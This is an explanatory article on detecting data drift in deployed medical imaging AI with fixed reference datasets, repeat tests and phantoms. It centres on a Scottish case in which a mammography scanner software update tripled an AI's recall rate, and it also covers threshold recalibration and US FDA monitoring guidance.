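# Monitoring data drift in deployed medical imaging AI with fixed reference datasets

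## What data drift is and what a fixed reference dataset can detect

Imaging AI is software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and CT scans, to help clinicians find disease. It gives each image a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1 for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and flags every image that scores above a decision threshold set by the manufacturer or the hospital. A locked model keeps the parameters it learned in training until the manufacturer issues an update, but the images it receives change as hospitals replace scanners, change protocols and serve different patients. Data drift is the change over time in the data that a deployed AI receives, compared with the data on which its makers developed it or a regulator approved it.

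People describe the consequences of drift in terms of sensitivity, specificity and recall rate. Suppose that 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 of them have cancer. The AI flags 9 of those 10, and also 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, is 891 out of 990, also 90%. Its recall rate, the share of all women it would call back for more tests, is 108 in 1,000, or 10.8%. (Machine-learning papers use "recall" to mean sensitivity.) Calculating the recall rate only requires counting flags, but sensitivity and specificity require ground truth, the best available correct answer for each image. Much of the difficulty of monitoring comes from the need for ground truth.

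### Covariate, target and concept drift

An AI learns from pairs of an image, X, and its correct answer, y, on the assumption that later pairs will follow the same joint distribution, P(X, y). In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the consensus of an expert group that the UK's medicines and devices regulator convened. They distinguish three ways this assumption can fail between an earlier period 1 and a later period 2.

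In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs changes, so that P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X). In one imaging example, a software update to mammography equipment altered pixel intensities and tripled an AI's recall rate, though the AI itself had not changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) treats the image as a function of the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A new scanner or protocol changes that function, so the same breast produces a different image.

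Target drift is a change in the distribution of labels, P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), which occurs when a condition becomes more or less common or clinicians label it differently. The COVID-19 pandemic changed how common pneumonia was, causing target drift for any chest X-ray model that had learned from pre-pandemic rates.

Concept drift is a change in how likely each label is for a given image, written P₁(y|X) ≠ P₂(y|X). Before 2020, a radiologist might have labelled a patchy, hazy pattern on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia. After 2020, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, the same pattern might get the label COVID-19 pneumonia.

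A single event can fit all of these formulas. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of chest X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, 13.5% of all X-rays show the shadow, and a patient who has the shadow has pneumonia with a probability of 0.04/0.135, or about 30%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 20%, the shadow appears on 24% of X-rays, and the probability that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia rises to 0.16/0.24, or about 67%. P(X), P(y) and P(y|X) have all changed, although the only cause is that pneumonia has become more common. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses stricter definitions that specify what stays constant in each type of shift. P(y|X) stays constant in covariate shift, while in label shift P(y) changes and P(X|y), the appearance of diseased and healthy images, stays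 constant. Under these definitions, the epidemic is a pure label shift.

Authors also disagree about which of these changes count as data drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* limits the term to a systematic shift in the input features. Dombrowski and colleagues apply it to any change over time in the joint distribution, which includes all three kinds. Rotalinti and colleagues count covariate and target drift as data drift but classify concept drift under "model drift". *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* distinguishes "virtual" drift, where the data change, from "real" drift, where the relation between variables changes. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper on ophthalmology, includes underperformance in its definition and separates drift over time from a move to a new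 setting.

Most of this is a matter of vocabulary, but one difference affects monitoring. Rotalinti and colleagues list a change of decision threshold among the causes of concept drift, but changing the threshold affects what the AI flags, not the relation between image and disease. It is a change to the software, and detecting it requires different tests from those that detect a change in that relation.

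### Why accuracy is hard to watch directly

Monitoring the data for drift would be less necessary if correct labels were steadily available. The obvious rule, which Guan and colleagues write as m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ, would then be to raise an alarm when a performance measure m, for the model f on recent labelled data D_t, falls more than a margin δ below its value on the original validation data D_val.

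D_t is hard to obtain. An expert panel is expensive, and a biopsy normally follows a suspicious finding, so images that the AI passed as clear tend to have no confirmed answer. A cancer that the AI missed may come to light only when symptoms appear or at the next screening round. Dombrowski and colleagues add that direct comparison with ground truth is often infeasible where AI already sorts the work. If the AI's output determines which images get a closer look, it also determines which ones get a label. Rotalinti and colleagues list sparse labels and delayed outcomes among the open research problems.

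The problem is worse when the disease is rare. In the screening example, the 90% sensitivity is based on ten cancers, so one more miss, which could easily happen by chance, would lower it to 80%.

Even an undisputed drop in accuracy does not reveal its cause, since covariate, target and concept drift can all produce the same decline. Rotalinti and colleagues therefore suggest first establishing whether performance has fallen, then examining the patients and measurements, and then reviewing the labelling and diagnostic standards. This process ranks the likely causes but does not prove any of them.

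### Three uses of fixed reference material

Hospitals and manufacturers can put reference material to work in three quite different ways, and the word "reference dataset" tends to blur them.

In baseline comparison, a monitoring system stores a set of images, or the AI's scores on them, and checks whether recent live images or scores still resemble that set. This requires no labels. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on this kind of data: how stable inputs and outputs are over time, and how far the AI's predictions diverge from a baseline recorded when deployment began.

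There are several ways to choose the reference data. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a network of hospitals sharing a model that predicts whether a breast cancer will respond completely to treatment. A monitoring program at each site compared batches of the model's outputs with a reference distribution drawn from that site, from all sites, from production data only, or from an adaptive scheme. Every version detected drift better than central monitoring of the pooled predictions, by 1.4 to 10.3% on the F1 score, which both missed drifts and false alarms lower. However, an adaptive reference that is updated with recent data can shift along with a slow drift and hide it, which is the main argument for keeping at least one reference fixed.

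The second use is repeat testing, in which staff run the deployed AI on the same labelled images at intervals and compare the results with earlier ones. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, describe how this would fit into the quality control that medical physicists already carry out on scanners. Under their approach, the vendor supplies a reference dataset with expected performance and tolerance limits. The hospital assembles a second set from its own patients, with enough annotated cases for each subgroup. Staff run both before clinical use begins and record the results as the baseline. Routine checks reuse the local set, and high-risk tools get a full re-validation every year. *An Introduction to Natural Language Processing Techniques and Framework for Clinical Implementation* (2023), which concerns radiation oncology, also calls for periodic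 tests with a stable reference dataset to check that outputs are stable.

In the third use, the reference is a phantom, a physical model of a body part with artificial tissue and sometimes artificial disease, which staff can scan as often as they like. Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, used a head phantom containing three aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), two 4 mm across and one 2 mm. They scanned it at 21 radiation doses, reconstructed the images by two methods and repeated everything three times, which gave 126 scans. A commercial AI already in clinical use at the hospital then processed each scan.

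In 126 scans of a phantom, the AI marked the easier 4 mm aneurysm 117 times, the other 4 mm aneurysm, which lay close to bone, 94 times, and the 2 mm one only 3 times. Five neuroradiologists judged the same three visible in 99.8%, 98.6% and 95.4% of their readings, respectively, and saw all three every time above 2 mGy (milligray, the unit of the scanner's dose index). With the hospital's standard reconstruction method, the AI found both larger aneurysms reliably at 8 mGy and above. With filtered back projection, an older method, it became inconsistent below 7 mGy and again at 15 and 19 mGy. The inconsistency at the higher doses is surprising, because radiologists expect a higher dose to give a better picture. The experiment used only one phantom and one scanner, and all three aneurysms were smaller than those for which US regulators had cleared the AI (larger than 5 mm). Still, a hospital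 could not have done this experiment on a patient, because giving someone 126 head scans would be indefensible.

Phantoms also have a known ground truth. *External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network* points out that the size of each artificial lesion and the radioactivity inside it are known, unlike in a clinical PET scan. The same paper notes that a phantom does not fully replicate a patient. A baseline also needs more than one exposure, because an AI's score for the same phantom can vary between exposures. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026), a mammography AI gave the lesion in a breast phantom an average risk score of 42 at ordinary clinical settings, with a standard deviation of 9.

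### Why the same files give the same answers

The repeat test is much narrower than a general check on whether the AI still works.

A locked model is a fixed function, so unless the manufacturer has built in some randomness, it gives every image in a fixed reference set the same score today as it did at installation. If the decision threshold has not changed, the flags are also the same, and because the labels are stored with the images, so are the sensitivity and specificity. Repeating the test would give the same results even if the hospital had replaced every scanner and the average age of its patients had doubled, because the stored images do not come from the new scanners or the new patients.

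If the results of a repeat test on the fixed reference dataset change, the cause must lie somewhere in the software chain, such as new parameters, a new threshold, a fault in the step that resizes or converts images, or a different computing set-up. The chain can also include programs that run before the algorithm. At the hospital where Goelz and colleagues worked, a separate program identified the body part and scan protocol, checked for technical problems and then passed the scan to the right algorithm. A repeat test covers that program only if staff send the stored files through it, as though they had just come from the scanner.

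The same model can give slightly different scores on the same images if the processor or software library changes. Computers round numbers, and a different processor or library may add them in a different order, which affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. In *Numerical Uncertainty of Convolutional Neural Networks Inference for Structural Brain MRI Analysis*, Gonzalez Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2023) added random rounding errors throughout the calculations of a neural network that outlines brain regions to measure the effect. Across repeated runs, the outlines had an average overlap score of 0.99, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.92 for a conventional image-processing program.

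Tiny differences can still change the result in a borderline case. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same medical models on one processor and on several, then searched for and found slightly altered images on which the two set-ups disagreed. Such disagreements appear only when the top answers are nearly tied, and because the team looked for these images deliberately, the experiment does not show how often ordinary images cause them. Monitoring should therefore compare raw scores, within a small tolerance, as well as flags. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.5001 to 0.4999 changes the flag but is negligible, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the flag unchanged but is large enough to raise with the vendor.

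The table applies the same reasoning to the other two uses.

| Cause of change | Baseline comparison with live data | Repeat test on stored files | Phantom scanned again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer updates the model or moves the decision threshold | Only if it covers the AI's scores and flags, not just the images | Yes | Yes, if the change affects the phantom's lesions |
| Fault in the software that routes, converts or resizes images | Only if it covers scores, or images taken after the faulty step | Yes, if the files enter before that step | Yes, if the fault affects phantom scans |
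| New scanner, scanner software, dose or reconstruction method | Yes, if images or scores shift enough | No | Yes, on each scanner where staff image it |
| Different patients | Yes, if images or scores shift enough | No | No |
| Disease becomes more or less common | Indirectly, through the mix of images or the share of flags | No | No |
| New diagnostic criteria for the same images | No | No, unless experts relabel the set | No |

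The columns are most informative when read together. If the phantom result changes but the repeat test gives the same scores as before, the software is probably intact and the scanner is the first thing to check. If neither changes but live images drift from the baseline, a change in the patients is the more likely explanation, although a stable result from one phantom cannot rule out every scanner fault.

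For changes in patients, equipment and protocols, Mahmood and colleagues recommend a review for distribution shifts together with re-validation against the reference datasets. This slightly overstates the value of re-validation, because repeating the test on the old files cannot detect any of those changes. Elsewhere in the same article they describe the remedy, an updated local test set that reflects what has changed. This requires new labels, and the results are no longer strictly comparable with earlier ones.

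When the clinical criteria for interpreting an image change, as in the bottom row, the images and the software can both stay the same. Comparing images or re-running the software therefore won't detect the change. Someone has to notice the new criteria and relabel images.

### How a two-sample test works

Baseline comparison uses a two-sample test to decide whether two collections of images differ by more than chance would explain. The test assumes that the reference set and the current batch come from the same distribution, P_ref(X) = P_cur(X), and calculates how unlikely a difference at least as large as the one observed would then be.

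Take average brightness, on an arbitrary scale, for five reference images and five recent ones:

- reference: 50, 52, 53, 55, 56 (mean 53.2)
- recent: 54, 57, 58, 60, 61 (mean 58.0)

The means differ by 4.8. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary, and all 252 ways of splitting the ten numbers into two groups of five are equally likely. Only 8 of them give a difference of 4.8 or more in either direction, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is statistically significant.

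The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the widest gap between the two datasets' cumulative shares. In the example, all five reference images have a brightness of 56 or less, but only one of the five recent images does, so the gap is 100% minus 20%, or 0.8. The test can detect a change in spread even when the averages are the same. The chi-squared test compares yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the AI flagged an image. If the AI flagged 50 of 1,000 reference images and 80 of 1,000 recent ones, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

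A mammogram has millions of pixels, too many to test individually, so the usual approach is to compress each image into a short list of features first. Dombrowski and colleagues describe an influential 2019 comparison of such methods, in which features were tested either separately or all together using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The comparison used handwritten digits and small photographs with artificial shifts, not radiology images. Testing 20 features separately, with a 5% false-alarm limit for each, produces an average of one false alarm per comparison when nothing has changed. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which makes small drifts harder to detect. Experiments are needed to determine how many images a test requires to detect a realistic drift.

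A monitoring system repeats the comparison every day or week and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Venugopal and colleagues plot this for a single scanner using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A software update came in week 6, and the divergence crossed the threshold in week 7. Staff paused the AI, corrected a preprocessing error and retested, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10.

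Such an alarm means that the data have changed, but the AI may still perform well. With enough images, a two-sample test will detect differences that don't affect any diagnosis. Rotalinti and colleagues grade drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. They point out that under covariate drift, a model may still rank patients correctly from least to most at risk while the number who score above the treatment threshold rises or falls. The clinic would then have a different number of people to treat, but a test of ranking would not detect the change.

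## The mammography software update that tripled an AI's recall rate

A commercial AI tested on breast screening mammograms from north-east Scotland ranked women well but flagged far too many of them. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, wanted to know whether Mia version 2.0.1, made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, would work as well there as it had elsewhere. Mia calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the four standard views of a screening examination, two of each breast. The manufacturer's preset decision threshold was 0.1117.

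The study was retrospective, so it did not affect patients' care. It covered 55,916 routine examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, in which screening had found 450 cancers. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron ran the software without seeing the outcomes, and academic data scientists evaluated the results in a workspace the company could not access.

At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the human readers had recalled 5.0%. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers, but no screening service can recall nearly half of the women it screens. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and had never evaluated it on the one used at this site. The researchers therefore gave Kheiron a sample of local examinations with known outcomes, which it used to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for the site.

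### A jump on a different date for each machine

With the new threshold in place, the researchers plotted Mia's recall rate for each machine over time. The rate jumped and stayed high on four of the five machines, each on a different date. Mia had not changed. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the technical data stored with every mammogram. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

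Version 1.7 accounted for 45,660 examinations and version 1.8 for 10,256. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% under version 1.8.

The human readers serve as a control. If the population of women attending had changed, the first reader's results should have changed too, but that reader's specificity was 95.1% before the upgrade and 95.6% after it, and sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%. The staggered dates are also evidence against a change in the population, which would have affected all the machines at about the same time. The upgrade contained several enhancements that could alter an image, and it is not known which part was responsible.

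The case is now a standard warning, which the Royal College of Radiologists repeats in its guidance, but accounts of it differ. The original study reported a threefold increase in the recall rate and an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) gives the increase as about fourfold and links it to Hologic version 1.10.0.412.

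### How a shift in scores triples the recalls

If the scores of women without cancer follow a normal curve and the decision threshold lies one standard deviation above their average, 16% of these women score above the threshold. An update that raises every score by 0.95 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 0.05 standard deviations above the new average, so 48% of the women exceed it. (This is close to the 47.7% above only by coincidence, because that figure came from a different threshold and combined both software versions.) A rise from 10% to 30%, closer to what happened in Grampian, takes a shift of about 0.76 standard deviations.

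Since all the scores move together, their order stays the same. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. If the scores of women with cancer follow a curve of the same width, centred 2.5 standard deviations higher, the AUC is 0.96 both before and after the update, while sensitivity rises from 93% to 99%. Someone who watched only these two measures would conclude that the AI was performing as well as before, or better. Raising the threshold by 0.95 standard deviations restores the original recall rate of 16% and sensitivity of 93%.

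A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the update lowered every score by 0.95 standard deviations, the AI's sensitivity would fall to 71%. It would also flag only 2.6% of healthy women, which might look like an improvement.

Real scores don't necessarily follow a normal curve, and an update can shift some more than others. Mia's AUC in the Scottish study was 0.95, but this figure pools both software versions, so it doesn't show on its own that the update left the ranking unchanged.

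### Resetting the threshold

Kheiron next calculated a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 examinations that had not been used for calibration.

| Reader | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 | 87.6% | 13.0% |
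| First human reader | 261 | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but would have failed to flag 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. "Restored" is only partly accurate, because a recall rate of 13.0% is more than twice the first reader's, and the UK programme accepts less than 9% after two readers and arbitration. The manufacturer recommends combining Mia with human readers.

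Recalibrating this way requires a lot of ground-truth data. The calibration sample included 200 confirmed cancers, which would take about 16 months to accumulate in Grampian, where screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the service carried out roughly 1,550 examinations a month. Too few had accumulated since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 extra cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines.

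The recall rate is available much sooner. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used it to adjust Google's mammography AI, which ran silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had chosen the initial thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, whose rate was by then 4.7% at both services. The AI's rate at the second service was still well outside that range.

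The AUC at the London sites was 0.98, the same as in the team's earlier retrospective study. In that study, Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine also implicated in Scotland, and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. So the problem is not limited to Mia, although Kelly and colleagues add that the mix of cases and the behaviour of the human readers had also changed.

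Practical obstacles can also prevent recalibration. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which the Scottish service tried version 3 of Mia on live screening of 10,889 women. The manufacturer advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints ruled this out, so the team used thresholds derived from the earlier data. The service also paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase reflects either natural variation or a change in machine software between the two studies, as the machines were by then running version 1.10. A service can pause updates for a seven-month study, but hardly for as long as it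 uses an AI.

### When a new threshold is not enough

Moving the threshold helps only if the AI still ranks cases well. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial AI, ProFound AI, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median score was 10 for Siemens machines and 8 for GE, but only 3 for Philips.

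A single threshold of 23 flagged 18.6% of all examinations. On the Philips machines it flagged only 5.0%, and the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found there. This kind of failure, in which the scores are too low, is easy to overlook. Separate thresholds of 37, 30 and 16 for Siemens, GE and Philips reduced the share of examinations flagged to 12.7% and raised overall sensitivity from 83.8% to 85.4%. But the AI still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that withdrawing the AI from some machines may be necessary. The separate thresholds would probably perform a little worse in practice, because the team chose and tested them on the same examinations.

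An ultrasound study shows more directly that an update can change the ranking. Shear wave elastography measures a lump's stiffness from the speed of a wave travelling through it, and malignant lumps tend to be stiffer. A software update widened the range of speeds it could record. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, built several models on data from 1,288 patients at multiple centres, all measured with the old software. They tested the models on 385 patients at another centre, 124 of whom had cancer. Physicians had measured each of these patients with both versions, so differences between patients could not explain the result.

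In the same patients, the average speed at the first measurement rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. The AUC of a regularised logistic regression rose from 0.902 to 0.941, and that of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, rose from 0.872 to 0.934. The AUC of a third model, which fits the data with connected straight-line segments, fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The models therefore did not just raise every score by the same proportion, since that would have left each AUC unchanged.

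These models work from a few numbers, chiefly age and wave speed, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about AI that reads whole mammograms. But the experiment does show that an update can change rankings and does not always do harm. After the same update, two of three models improved and one declined. The decline was the least certain of the three results (p = 0.045).

### Correcting the scores automatically

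Kheiron and Imperial College London developed a way to adjust scores without waiting for labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call it unsupervised prediction alignment. It leaves the threshold where it is and rescales the scores:

1. Store the AI's scores on a reference set from a familiar scanner, and work out what share of them falls below each value.
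2. Do the same for recent scores from the changed scanner.
3. Convert each new score to the reference score that has the same share below it.

For example, if 90% of the reference scores fall below 0.30 and 90% of the scores after an update fall below 0.45, a new score of 0.45 becomes 0.30. The conversion never changes the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the AUC.

The experiments used a simple purpose-built neural network, not Mia. The reference set consisted of 3,221 British examinations from Hologic machines, and the team applied the network to three other makes of scanner. On images from IMS Giotto, an Italian make, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The index barely changed on the Siemens scanners (0.599 to 0.594) and the GE scanners (0.644 to 0.640), where the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity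 and specificity by raising one and lowering the other by about the same amount. About 250 unlabelled examinations from the new scanner and about 1,000 from the reference set were enough for the correction.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from one scanner, with 250 examinations a week. Each week they refitted the correction to the previous two weeks of scores, which restored the balance quickly but not immediately. In the first week after such an update, the correction is still based entirely on old images, and in the second week it is based on an equal mix of old and new. It fits the new images properly only from the third week.

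The method assumes that only the scanner has changed. It adjusts the new scores to match the distribution of the old ones, so the AI keeps flagging about the same share of patients even if cancer becomes more or less common. This is usually harmless in screening, where cancer is rare and its frequency fairly stable. But if an AI flags 10% of patients at a clinic for women with symptoms, and the share with cancer rises to 15%, holding the AI to 10% makes it miss at least a third of the cancers. The corrected recall rate would not show the rise, so a monitoring system also needs to keep the raw scores.

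Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that someone can investigate. They also acknowledge that the method cannot repair a fall in the AUC, so it would not help in cases like the third elastography model. Because the correction changes how a medical device behaves after its release, manufacturers would have to agree on it with regulators beforehand.

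### How often the machines change

The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues suggests that what happened after one upgrade in one Scottish region could happen many more times. They invited 35 medical physics departments, which test the UK's mammography machines, to send header data from images of a standard phantom. Twenty-eight sent data on 498 machines from January 2023 to February 2024.

The machines were of seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the software that controls image acquisition. Each model also had between three and ten image processing versions or settings. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and each processed images differently. One unit had a Siemens configuration named after it. The dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard, and only about a third used the standard. Hologic machines had two designs of anti-scatter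 grid, the part that blocks stray X-rays before they reach the detector.

To track changes over time, Mackenzie and colleagues reviewed 410 phantom images taken by one department on 26 Hologic machines between 2011 and 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at any one time. One version was used for ten years, others for only a year or two. Release notes for various versions list a higher dose for small breasts, new processing of the skin line and changes to the brightness of implants. Hospitals cannot always reverse an update that causes problems.

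The audit collected settings but did not run any AI, so it does not show how many of these differences would shift an AI's scores. The team plans to test that next.

Mackenzie and colleagues also see a strong argument for training AI on unprocessed images. A mammography machine first produces a "for processing" image, close to what the detector recorded, then sharpens edges, reduces noise and adjusts contrast to make a "for presentation" image that suits the human eye. The unprocessed image may contain information that these steps discard, and it should change less often because the steps change with the software. AI companies use processed images mainly because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones.

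If the cause was in the image processing, the Scottish upgrade might not have affected an AI that worked from unprocessed images. Changes in dose, detector and grid would still affect such an AI, because they alter the image before it is processed. Hospitals would also have to start storing the unprocessed files and send them to the AI by a separate route, while radiologists kept reading the processed ones.

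### Which reference material would have caught the upgrade

Of the three uses of reference material, baseline comparison had the best chance of detecting the change with the equipment and images already at hand. A monitoring system could have stored Mia's usual flag rate for each machine, about 10%, and raised an alarm whenever Mia flagged 20 or more of 100 consecutive women. If the rate had stayed at 10%, about 0.2% of batches would have triggered the alarm by chance, compared with 99% if the rate had risen to 30%. Each machine in Grampian examined about 310 women a month on average, so the first full batch after an upgrade would have taken about ten days to collect.

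The system would have had to treat each machine separately. If the recall rate on one machine in five rises from 10% to 30%, the rate for the whole service rises only to 14%, just above the 13.2% that Mia had reached in an ordinary month. Smaller shifts would take longer to find in any case, and Kelly and colleagues found that recall and cancer detection varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

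Comparing the images without the AI's scores is less reliable. Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change in the Scottish images as hardly visible to the human eye. A statistical test would have detected the change only if it compared features that the upgrade had altered. A program that read the version number in each image's header would have detected the upgrade with the first patient, but it could not have shown whether the upgrade mattered. Version numbers also don't fully identify the processing settings, since the audit found up to five combinations of settings within a single group of Hologic versions.

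Retesting Mia on stored mammograms would not have detected the effect of the software update, because those images keep their old processing. Once the recall rate had jumped, though, identical scores on the retest would have shown that Mia itself had not changed. A hospital that had kept the unprocessed images and could run them through version 1.8 could have measured the shift in scores before using the upgrade on patients.

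A phantom could have revealed the problem on the day of the upgrade, if staff had scanned it just before and after and run Mia on both images. The physics department behind the long-term audit typically tests each machine every six months, so routine testing might not have revealed the problem for months. The phantom would also have to resemble a breast closely enough for the AI to give it a meaningful score. The one in the audit does not, and its makers build it with enough variation that two copies can look different. De Vries and colleagues propose realistic breast phantoms for this purpose. Even with a realistic phantom, one exposure before and one after would be too few, because an AI's score for the same phantom can vary so much. Averaging nine exposures would cut that variation to a third, if the exposures vary independently.

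## What US and EU regulators ask manufacturers to monitor

When a scanner update tripled the recall rate of a mammography AI in Scotland, researchers running a study noticed the change. In ordinary use, the law determines whether the manufacturer, the hospital or nobody has to watch for such changes. On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, asked for public comment on how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how they detect drift (docket FDA-2025-N-4203). Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

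### What FDA asked

FDA (2025) linked the request to a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, where participants discussed how to evaluate AI devices after deployment. One passage of the request directly concerns reference datasets. The passage states that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective testing or "static benchmarks", which help to establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, singled it out as a possible warning to manufacturers. The passage is correct, but a monitoring system also needs a baseline to compare the live data with.

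The law firm Covington lists six areas of questions:

- which measures best capture safety, effectiveness and reliability
- which tools people use for monitoring, and how they divide the work between human reviewers and software
- which data sources work best, such as health records, device logs or patients' own reports, and how to deal with gaps in them
- what triggers a closer evaluation, and how organisations respond when performance falls
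- how the behaviour of users affects performance
- what barriers, incentives and privacy protections matter in practice

FDA wanted methods that organisations already use at scale in clinical settings, supported by real-world evidence. That excludes most drift-detection research, which relies on simulations and retrospective data. FDA did not directly ask in any of the six areas who should be responsible for monitoring or pay for it, although its question about incentives comes close.

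The request sets no policy. Covington notes that FDA said the request does not signal proposed or final expectations, and that FDA left open how it would use the answers. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that again invited comments on monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* points out that this paper does not set policy either.

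### What binds manufacturers in the United States

No general US rule requires manufacturers of imaging AI to look for drift. They must have a quality system and report adverse events, but the reporting form classifies these events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. A patient recall rate that triples because someone else updated the scanner does not clearly fit any of these categories.

FDA's fullest account of drift monitoring is in draft guidance from January 2025, which has 67 pages of recommendations covering the whole life of an AI device (Al-Faruque, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, 2025). *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* (Yoo and Bailey, 2025) describes the monitoring plan that the draft recommends. The manufacturer would explain how it will detect and assess changes in performance, look for causes such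 as changes in the inputs or patient population, and deliver corrections promptly. It could include this plan in its application as a way to control risk.

The draft uses "data drift" narrowly, for changes in the systems that produce the AI's inputs, and lists changes in patients and disease patterns separately. For testing before release, it mentions AUC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, results for patient subgroups, and studies of the output's repeatability. The draft only recommends including a monitoring plan in applications, but Yoo and Bailey think FDA may eventually require one.

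The draft had a mixed reception. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* counts 48 submissions by the close of comments in April 2025, some of which asked FDA to limit the guidance to advanced kinds of AI. Two major trade associations argued that the draft partly repeated existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version only on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the document was still a draft and that FDA had moved it up to its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

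In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer agrees with FDA in advance which updates it may make and how it will test each one. FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued it again in August 2025. The guidance covers the contents of a plan, FDA's review of it, and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

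The guidance is not binding, but a plan has legal effect once FDA has authorised it. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to an approved high-risk device generally requires a supplementary application, but a change consistent with the plan does not, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements that each update must meet.

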